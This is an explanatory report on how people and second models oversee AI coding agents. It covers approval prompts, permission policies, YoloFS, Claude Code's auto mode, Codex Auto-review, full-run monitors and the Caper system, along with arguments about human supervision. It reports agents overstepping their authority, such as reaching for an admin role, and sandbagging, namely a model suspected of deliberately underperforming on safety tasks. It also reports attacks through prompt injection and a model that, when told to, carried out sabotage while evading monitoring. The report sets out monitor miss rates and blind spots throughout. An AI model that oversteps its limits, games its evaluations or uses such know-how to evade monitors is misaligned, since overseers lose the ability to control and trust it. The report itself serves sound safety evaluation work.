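A monitor could pick out the few choices a user would want to check, instead of summarising everything. In the aquarium task, it might have reported only that the youth price was an estimate. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to measure how well current models can do this. It has three parts with 100 examples each, all from software engineering.

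One part uses the real coding sessions described earlier, in which a user later objected to a decision the agent had made. For the second, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's documentation and asked models to find behavior in the code that the remaining text didn't specify. For the third, they changed five behaviors in each project without making its existing tests fail, and the models had to find all five. One change replaced an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of their meaning, which would alter what an evaluation score measured.

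The researchers compared giving eight models the original evidence with giving them a version in which a program had grouped related pieces, linked them and kept references to their sources. The grouping follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model.

Grouping the evidence usually helped. On the real sessions, seven of the eight models became better at identifying the decision that needed the user's attention. Claude Sonnet 5's score, for example, rose from 0.378 to 0.480 out of 1. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so they might do better with more.

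A model may locate a problem without being able to explain it. When GPT-5.6 Sol looked for changed behaviors, grouping the evidence raised its score for locating them from 0.464 to 0.671, but its score for explaining them stayed at 0.598. A supervisor who received its report would look at the right lines of code more often but would get no better explanation of the changes.

The monitors did worse on long sessions, which are also harder for people and so are where a user most needs a monitor's help. Averaged over three models, monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of real sessions, but in only 42% of the longest third. Grouping the evidence raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

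All 100 of the real sessions contained a decision worth raising, and the monitors' instructions included this fact. The scores therefore don't measure how often a monitor would interrupt users unnecessarily in ordinary work. Frequent false alarms would recreate approval fatigue.

Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, test data had leaked into a model's training and made the model appear to improve. With the new review step, Codex reported the leak to the user and kept the original version. Without it, Codex didn't report the main problem in any of the five tasks. These were selected demonstrations, and the researchers didn't measure whether people make better decisions when a monitor points them to a choice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface also listed the agent's assumptions, and people still missed nearly half of the wrong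 answers, which is a reason for caution.

### Policies written in advance

People can write a policy when they are rested and have no task waiting, and it also works when the agent runs unattended. In Yan's preregistered study, however, people who wrote rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval for the difference, 8.1 to 32.1 percentage points).

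For a third group in Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the agent's 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task.

| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model passed on ten actions (44 people) | Wrote four rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
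| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Prompts for overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Fewer prompts alone didn't lead to better decisions. The third group saw the same seven overreaching actions among far fewer harmless ones, but blocked no more of the seven than people who saw all 18 actions. Longer series of prompts could still tire people, since 18 are too few to tire many. The result suggests that cutting prompts helps mainly when there are a lot of them to begin with. The rule-writers saved about 13 seconds compared with people who approved every action, but that difference could be chance.

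The rules protected people poorly because most were set to "ask", which left the decision until a prompt appeared, and participants then often went against their earlier intentions. Before the simulated day began, they had said what they would want in several example cases. "Ask" rules later prompted participants 56 times about actions to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of these.

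A firmer rule on access to private information could have blocked more overreach. Both of the agent's attempts to read private data went beyond the task, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking any required work. Only ten of the 35 rule-writers chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 resulting requests. If those 23 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked about 53% of all overreach instead of 40%, still less than the share blocked by people who approved each action. But participants didn't know in advance what the agent would try to do, and across all four categories, "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

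The approval rate among rule-writers was high partly because people who firmly objected to a kind of action could forbid it and never see a prompt for it, which left the less worried people to answer. But this can't explain why rule-writers blocked a smaller share of overreach overall, because that figure covers the whole group. People may have relaxed once they had written rules, or a prompt they had asked for may have felt like part of the plan, but Yan's study can't show which.

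Participants who approved overreach in this experiment also weren't always missing a danger. The seven actions included buying $12 travel insurance and calling the airport to confirm a flight. Some participants may have welcomed the help, and none risked real money or data. The researcher assigned some later participants directly to the rule-writing group instead of at random, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those recruited before that.

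Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a company that judged its permission settings by user satisfaction would not have noticed that one design let through much more overreach.

In a real product, rules like these would be less reliable because software would have to decide which actions count as "deleting something" or "spending money". Yan tested how well a language model does this by simulating a "never" rule for each kind of action. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the rest. The people in the experiment didn't face such mistakes because Yan had assigned every action to its category beforehand.

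Wang and colleagues argue that with every current way of involving people, more security takes more effort. They rank approving each action as the most secure method and the one that takes the most effort, and written policies as somewhat less secure. Yan's results fit that ranking for security, but the expected saving in effort was small.

### Showing effects instead of commands

Approvals and rules are both hard to get right when people can't tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, mostly from the issue pages of software projects. The reports include confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm.

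Weak review by users contributed to 105 of the 290 problems. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effects clear (six reports involved both). These counts don't measure how often review fails, because people rarely report a prompt that worked. Better wording would have addressed only a minority of the 105 cases, because in most of them there was no prompt to improve. A new design therefore also has to interrupt people rarely enough that they leave it switched on.

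An approval prompt can leave out information a person needs to judge a request. For example, when an agent asks to build a program, the prompt shows only the build command. That command may run a script hidden in an outside package, and the script may read the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers. The command looks the same whether the package is safe or malicious.

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that lets the agent run the build without a permission prompt, but holds every change in a separate area and leaves the original files alone. If the script tries to read the SSH key, the filesystem blocks it and asks the user whether to allow access to that particular file. The agent can't commit its own changes, so at the end of the session the user sees which files it added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either commits the changes or discards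 them.

This has the user judge access to a file rather than a command. Someone who doesn't understand a complicated command may still know that a build shouldn't read an SSH key. A refusal also applies to the file, so the agent can't get around it by using another command. Because the original files stay intact until the user commits, the user can let the agent continue and judge the result later. But undo can't reverse the leak of a secret, so the filesystem prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

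Many of the reported accidents were the kind that an undo feature could reverse. Among the 207 reports of actual damage or demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was permanent. Harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of reports, so users relying on the project's version control could have missed it or been unable to restore the files.

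The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. After each command, Claude Code saw a list of the changed files. In eight tasks, it recognised the damage and reversed it without help. In the other three, it accepted the changes. For example, it judged that an installation script's new settings looked "safe and expected", although the script had overwritten the user's own.

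YoloFS still held those changes for the user to reject, but no user took part. A person would have seen the same plausible settings that misled the agent, though the owner of the files might have recognised that the old ones were gone. In a separate test of 112 routine tasks, a script, not a person, answered the permission requests, and it always chose "allow". YoloFS cut the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 with ordinary Claude Code to 0.4, while success rates stayed almost the same (99% and 98%). The tests show that the design can reduce prompts and let users undo damage, but they didn't measure whether people make better decisions when they see effects instead of commands.

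Such a test would need to include long sessions. If an agent changes 300 files, people might skim the final list and commit all the changes at once. Undo also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% discovered it later and 8% remained unaware.

YoloFS protects files on the user's own machine, so it couldn't restore a branch deleted from a shared server or recall an email that has been sent. For actions like these, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and deletions that go to a recycle bin first. Yan suggests, but hasn't tested, a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. A countdown would interrupt people less than a prompt, but the action would go ahead if the supervisor was away,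 whereas YoloFS refuses a request that nobody answers.

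## Can a second model do the approving?

A second model can answer an approval prompt within seconds, even when the human supervisor is unavailable. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both work this way. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's reviewer stopped far more of the planted commands than the paid testers did. But in published tests, auto mode missed from about 6% to 81% of harmful actions, depending on the kind of action.

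### How auto mode decides

Most of an agent's actions never reach the reviewing model. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the harness first applies fixed rules that allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching text, and commands that match a narrow rule the user has written. The harness also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

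The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only "yes" or "no" to blocking the action, without written reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the model flags the action, it receives the same material again in the second stage and is asked to reason step by step before deciding. The first stage keeps cost and delay low, and the second lets through harmless actions that the first flagged.

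The reviewer must judge what an action would do, regardless of how the agent words the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate the script. The reviewer must also decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. Anthropic reports an internal case in which a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. The role would have provided that access, but auto mode blocked it because the user had asked for much less.

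When the reviewer blocks an action, the harness sends the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. The agent usually continues from there. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness goes back to prompting the user for approval, which also brings in a person when the reviewer is mistaken.

### What the reviewer is allowed to read

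Auto mode's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's messages, which might contain excuses for its actions, or the results of the tool calls, which might contain planted instructions.

Anthropic tested other arrangements. A reviewer that also read the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on real cases of overreach, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced it. A reviewer that read only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

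Under Anthropic's arrangement, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or made it up. Subagents cause another difficulty. A subagent gets its instructions from the main agent, and a reviewer that saw only those instructions would treat them as the user's, so any task the main agent invented would look authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the subagent's actions when the subagent reports back.

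OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice. It says its Auto-review model reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The model can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does. Such a reviewer could find out who owns the job, but a persuasive agent or a planted instruction has more ways to influence it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) treats the choice of what a monitor should see as an open question for anyone building one.

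### The first error rates

According to error rates Anthropic published in March, adding the second stage reduces needless blocks but lets through more calls that should be blocked. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%. If nearly all of the 10,000 calls in the test were harmless, needless blocks fell from about 850 to about 40. But the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real cases of overreach, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

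The second stage was bound to raise the miss rate, because it can release an action that the first stage flagged but can't catch one that the first stage let through. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. That is reasonable for most work, since users might well switch off a reviewer that blocked one harmless call in 12, but someone running an agent on a payroll system might prefer more interruptions and fewer misses. The 17% is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

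In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force push. In other cases it relied too much on the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

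A more capable model might interpret such requests better, but some don't contain the information it would need. The user who wanted old branches cleaned up may never have thought about the remote ones. The reviewer then has to guess or check with the user, and checking brings back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

### Five tests with five different answers

Apollo Research tested auto mode in a two-week pilot by planting attacks in records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

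Anthropic's headline figure, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, combines the unseen attacks with those Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the other two figures imply that it fell to about 8%. That would still be a solid improvement, and Anthropic couldn't have tuned the reviewer to those attacks.

The 7% and the 17% from March come from different kinds of actions, so they don't show that auto mode now misses less than half as much. The 52 actions in March were Claude's own attempts to be helpful, and they were close to what the user had requested. Apollo's attacks were synthetic and more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. No plausible user wants their passwords sent to a stranger, so the reviewer may rarely have had to judge whether the user had consented, which is where it did worst. Anthropic warns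 against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

Auto mode did much worse on ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for work on software infrastructure in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful ones.

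Part of the problem was that the reviewer never checked edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. When a command-line tool was missing, for instance, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had much the same effect as running the command. But the reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance.

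| What auto mode's reviewer had to judge | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4%, on separate real traffic |
| 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4%, on the same traffic |
| 160 actions on deliberately ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, also shown to testers | 11.0% | Not reported |
| Planted attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |

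Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict the 17%, because the work was fundamentally different. They also tested the system in or before April, before the later improvements. Real users rarely write requests designed to be ambiguous, but they do write vague ones. The table suggests that the reviewer does well when an action would be wrong for almost any user, and badly when whether it's wrong depends on what the particular user meant.

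Auto mode can also fail under deliberate attack. Willison (2026) describes attacks by an independent researcher in which auto mode sometimes let malicious code run and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. He agrees with the researcher that agents exposed to attackers need a sandbox.

### Auto-review in Codex

Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox. It refused seven of the 720 such requests in OpenAI's snapshot. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review therefore reduced the number of prompts a person had to answer from 720 to three.

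Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests that staff approve. It is weak evidence of good judgement, since staff may have approved some of those requests without reading them.

OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions. Among actions caused by prompt injection, it stopped 99.3% of those that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, although OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious and its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. These rates are similar to Anthropic's on planted commands, but each company chose its own cases, so the rates don't show which reviewer is better.

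Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested both products on the same 72 prompt injections, trying each one ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With no reviewer, only 0.09% of the attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models, so there was almost nothing left for the reviewer to stop. The result is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer helps, though Anthropic presents it as a success for auto mode.

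The same test is better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer. In full-access mode, which has no reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks on Sol succeeded, compared with 5.83% in Auto-review mode, a reduction of about 70%. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, which full-access mode also removes. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

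Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. In that case, the model's refusal overrides the user's approval unless the user changes the settings or runs the command by hand.

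In their own attacks, Trębacz and colleagues also misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this kind ever to give firm guarantees.

### Monitors that read the whole run

Harm can build up over steps that each look acceptable, so OpenAI also uses monitors that review the full sequence of an agent's actions and events. OpenAI says the monitors it uses inside the company check this sequence, including tool actions and the agent's available reasoning, for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

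The monitors alert people rather than approve actions, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a critical security boundary has probably been broken, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to show that it's a false alarm or pause the work. Less serious alerts go out with less urgency. If both steps take as long as the targets allow, an agent could continue for an hour after the monitor detected the problem. That would have been fast enough to matter in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but it is too slow to stop a deletion, which takes seconds.

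When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. It also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's reasoning is less incriminating and tends to be shorter, and the model has more control over what it writes there.

For ordinary overreach this may not matter much. OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the model's reasoning, and monitors that read only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol. The reasoning matters more when the action looks innocent. If a model does poor work on a safety test, for example, its actions alone may not show whether it couldn't do better or wasn't trying.

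OpenAI also told Astra to carry out sabotage in a test environment and hide it. Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert in the company's production monitoring. A stricter monitor that read everything caught nearly all the attempts, but OpenAI had built it with little concern for false alarms, and a company can't page its security team for each one.

OpenAI still calls alignment the main way to prevent this kind of harm and monitoring an additional layer, though part of the evidence for Astra's alignment comes from monitors that read its reasoning. Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it doesn't like. This is a concern rather than a finding, but his work puts him in a good position to judge. OpenAI says it won't accept monitoring declining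 past a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations.

### Running the command first

Auto mode and Auto-review share a weakness with approval prompts. They judge a command before it runs, and its text may not reveal what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues proposed running the command before deciding whether to approve it.

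Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox and runs the command there with the network switched off. It condenses a record of the run into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys. A model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the sandbox keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

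Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. One, SABER, has 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request can lead to harm, such as leaking a password. In the other, which they built from the YoloFS tasks, the damage is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks is paired with a harmless one that has the same request and command.

| System | SABER: ended in harm | SABER: completed safely | Hidden damage: ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
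|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | None possible |
| Auto mode, with other companies' models | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | None possible |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper's 6.7% on SABER compares with at least 14.8% for each of the six existing systems, four of which aren't in the table. The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same reviewing model. Neither the agent's model nor the reviewing model was Anthropic's, so the auto mode figures don't describe what Anthropic's customers get. YoloFS might have done better in real use, where a person reviews the changes before keeping them. In this test only the agent could undo changes, and it did so in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks.

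Without the report of effects, Caper's own reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous versions. With the report, it blocked 1.0%. Asking the model to predict the effects from the command and its files prevented slightly more harm than observing them (3.9% of dangerous tasks ended in harm), but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

Observation helps only if the reviewing model can interpret the results. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker reviewing model, adding the report reduced needless blocks but raised the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 25.5% to 33.3%. Agents also completed fewer SABER tasks safely with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval at all (57.4%), partly because they declined or stopped to ask more often with Caper.

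Caper can't undo anything outside its sandbox, so the network has to be off. If a command tried to delete remote branches, Caper would record the attempt to contact the server but not the loss of anyone's work, and the model would again have to judge the command from its text. Malicious code could also wait until after approval to do its damage, and neither benchmark included such an attack. The researchers recommend combining Caper with sandboxing and human review of high-stakes actions.

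### The work that remains for people

People still have to specify what each of these systems should protect. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in, and the operator has to list any other services that count as internal. Anthropic also lets organisations add actions that the reviewer must never approve, even at a user's request. If the reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises operators to add narrow exceptions to the sandbox so that those requests no longer need review. People can make these decisions before the work starts, but Yan's participants, who also wrote their rules in advance, left most of the difficult choices for later.

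People also have to judge the actions the reviewer blocks, most of which will be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 reviewed actions is harmful and that the reviewer performs as auto mode did on real cases in March. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about eight of the ten harmful ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be false alarms. The agent handles most blocks by finding another approach, but a user who keeps seeing needless refusals may start overriding them by habit.

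Users may not be asked about the mistakes they could most easily correct. If the reviewing model wrongly classifies an action as one the user has consented to, it approves the action without asking. A user who told an agent to "clean up the PR" knows that this didn't mean a force push, but finds out about the push only afterwards.

Someone therefore has to check the approvals as well as the refusals. Reading a random sample of approvals would be nearly useless, because in the same example only about one in 5,900 would be harmful. Planting known bad actions, as Apollo Research did, measures the miss rate with far less effort. Apollo recommends repeating such tests when a developer releases a new version of the monitor or when the models being monitored become riskier. Apollo sells a monitoring product and is looking for customers for these tests, but the advice is sound. It also applies when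 an operator rewrites the reviewer's rules.

An audit should also cover actions that never reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found one Codex user at OpenAI whose settings always allowed the agent to start a second Codex session with no approvals and no sandbox. A better reviewer would not have helped, but a person reading the settings file could have spotted the problem quickly.

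## What are the arguments for and against relying on a human supervisor?

In experiments, people have done poorly at catching harmful commands among routine ones, which is a good reason not to treat approval prompts as a reliable filter. But this doesn't settle whether to rely on a human supervisor, because some arguments on each side don't depend on how many harmful commands people catch.

### What only the user knows

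Wang and colleagues argue that agent security can't do without people, because the same action can be right for one user and wrong for another, and the request may not show which. Users write imprecise requests, such as "fix this bug", and a model that reviews actions against the request doesn't have the information the request leaves out. A more capable model wouldn't have it either, because only the user knows facts such as how much risk they would accept. A user can also state an intention directly, as a rule that software can check instantly, such as one that lets the agent read only the project folder. Without such a rule, a reviewing model has to guess whether reading a list of system accounts is "relevant" to fixing a web app.

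But people who know what they want may not be able to tell whether a shell command does it. In Yan's experiment, people approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had earlier said they would never want. Software may also be able to infer some of what users want. Wang and colleagues cite a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy, but that accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often those users approved requests. Claude Code users, for example, approve 97% of requests, so a program that always predicted approval would be 97% accurate.

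The argument from intent therefore supports asking the user a question more than showing them a command, since they can say which branches they meant without reading any code. The argument is weaker when the supervisor isn't the user, because a colleague on the security team, for example, may know no more about the request's purpose than a reviewing model does.

People may also make different mistakes than a model does. If so, a person's check would be useful even if the model were better overall. For example, if a model missed 11% of harmful actions, a person missed half, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 5.5% would get past both. Wang and colleagues add that planted text that manipulates the agent might also manipulate the reviewing model. An attacker would have to deceive a person in some other way.

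Anthropic's testers showed little sign of this independence, but they had no private knowledge to draw on. A fairer test would have people judge how an agent handled their own vague requests. Auto mode's reviewer did no better than chance on this kind of work.

### Consent, and the price of a pause

Besides catching mistakes, human supervision can be justified on grounds of accountability. When an agent deletes a customer's records or pays an invoice, some person or company has to answer for it, and a model can't pay compensation or lose a licence. On this view, whoever will be accountable for an irreversible act should decide whether it happens, even if they nearly always approve.

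This kind of consent might require few prompts. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, a user who approved only irreversible actions would see eight prompts per 1,000 actions and would reach the fiftieth prompt after 6,250 actions. But nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that handles payments or customers' email would probably ask far more often.

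A click doesn't prove that a person understands what they are agreeing to, and consent means little without that understanding. The person clicking may also have no right to consent. The remote branches in Anthropic's example belonged to a whole team, and no OpenAI employee could have authorised an agent to take non-public data from Australia's Medicare portal. User approval isn't enough to protect other people's systems, which need barriers that the user can't remove.

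The fourth argument for human approval is that stopping an agent costs little compared with repairing the harm. Asking is worthwhile when

**p × c × L > k**

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, c is the supervisor's catch rate, L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and k is the cost of the interruption. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and an interruption costs $1 of the user's time. If the supervisor catches 90% of harmful actions, asking is worthwhile when a harmful action would cost more than about $1,100. If the supervisor catches 13.6%, as the testers did, the threshold is about $7,400. Losing a company's live database could cost far more than that, so even a poor supervisor may be worth asking.

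The formula treats each pause separately, but a prompt about a trivial action may make the user less attentive to the next one, which lowers c for the prompts that matter. The value of k can also be high, since an agent that asks at midnight may wait until morning for an answer. Both are reasons to save prompts for actions that could cause large losses.

### False assurance and blame

A weak check can do harm if people believe it is strong. Suppose prompts stop 13.6% of harmful actions, and an operator, reassured by them, gives the agent wider access. If that access leads to 16% more harmful actions, it cancels out the benefit of the prompts.

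In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people couldn't do the supervising they required. He also argued that the promise of a human check helped agencies justify using flawed algorithms. He proposed "institutional oversight" instead, in which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that people could supervise it, then submit its plans for democratic review and approval. Green wasn't writing about AI agents, but few developers of agents could meet that standard of evidence today.

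An operator could avoid false assurance by keeping the approval prompts but assuming in its risk estimates that they stop nothing. This can be hard in a large organisation, where an auditor may see "human approval" on a checklist and not ask how well it works.

Nominal supervision also affects who gets the blame when an automated system fails. Madeleine Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" in 2019 to describe how the nearest person absorbs the blame despite having had little control over the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. For example, someone who approves a build command with a malicious script hidden behind it has, on paper, authorised whatever the script does.

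In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) apply Elish's idea to agents. They cite OpenAI's 2025 announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, which warned of new risks but assured users that "you're always in control". They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system's limits, can see what it is doing and can direct it. Confirmation prompts are often easier to build than usable accounts of an agent's work, and in the products Passi and Singh observed, developers gave more attention to ways of intervening, such as pause buttons, than to helping users understand when to use them.

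Taking the person out of the process might leave nobody accountable, rather than shift the blame to the people who designed it. Passi and Singh would instead give supervisors the time, training and authority to do the job, including the power to halt an agent or revoke its credentials. They also want organisations to secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent.

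These measures cost money and slow work down. In *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), an opinion column for SiliconANGLE, the industry analyst Jason Bloomberg predicts that business pressure will defeat such controls. He offers no data, but Claude Code users have already switched off approval prompts in a quarter of interactive sessions.

### Speed and habit

Even a supervisor with enough authority may be unable to keep up with the agents. Passi and Singh describe a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To produce a one-line answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

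Anthropic replies that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not following every step. It advises governments against requiring approval of every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in avoiding such a requirement, but its own data on how poorly people answer prompts support the point.

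A human supervisor has to notice when they need to intervene, which may be harder outside software. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. Checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

A well-chosen signal can reduce how much a supervisor has to read. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab testing how well agents could analyse videos of fruit flies. Ryo, the lead researcher, plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so he could see at a glance whether the analysis had gone badly wrong. But the plot couldn't show every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confused the two conventions could attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looked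 right.

The last objection is that repeated prompts train people to click through them. Mitchell and colleagues think this could also affect the agents themselves, because developers often use approvals and other user behavior to train or evaluate them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favor agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later users less careful. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk partly from research on chatbots that flatter their users and don't measure it in agents.

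One argument for relying on a human supervisor is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent prompts the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

Wang and colleagues see reason for hope in how browser warnings about insecure connections improved. Most people ignored the early warnings, and some experts wanted to abolish them. They report that people's responses improved dramatically after designers simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic. Agents are harder to supervise because turning back is usually a safe response to a browser warning, but refusing every request from an agent would stop the work.

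### More automation or less autonomy

People who agree that human approval works badly can draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic automated more of the supervision by handing most approvals to a second model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy. Their argument suggests giving an agent less freedom if supervisors can't keep up with it.

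Mitchell's 2025 position is compatible with the 2026 paper she also led, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, if much of people's control comes from limiting what agents can do without approval, as the later paper recommends. Control that relies mainly on supervision offers little protection if supervising agents makes people worse at it. The main objection to tighter limits is that they also block or delay useful work, and most of what agents do is harmless.

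Perhaps few current agents are as autonomous as the ones Mitchell opposed in 2025. Anthropic estimated that 73% of its customers' tool calls involved a person in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Both figures are probably overestimates.

A third response is that better alignment will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. They also argue that some failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs. If developers train agents on the ratings of inattentive users, alignment training could reward behavior that makes supervision harder.

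### What governments require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. The classification depends largely on how an organisation uses the system. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that tidies the branches in a programmer's code repository normally wouldn't.

The Act requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision updated to July 2026, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

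- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Under the article, these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so they vary with the system. Meeting the last one can take more than an ordinary stop button. If a user interrupts an agent while it is moving a database, for example, some records may be in the old system and some in the new one. The provider has to plan for such interruptions to make stopping safe.

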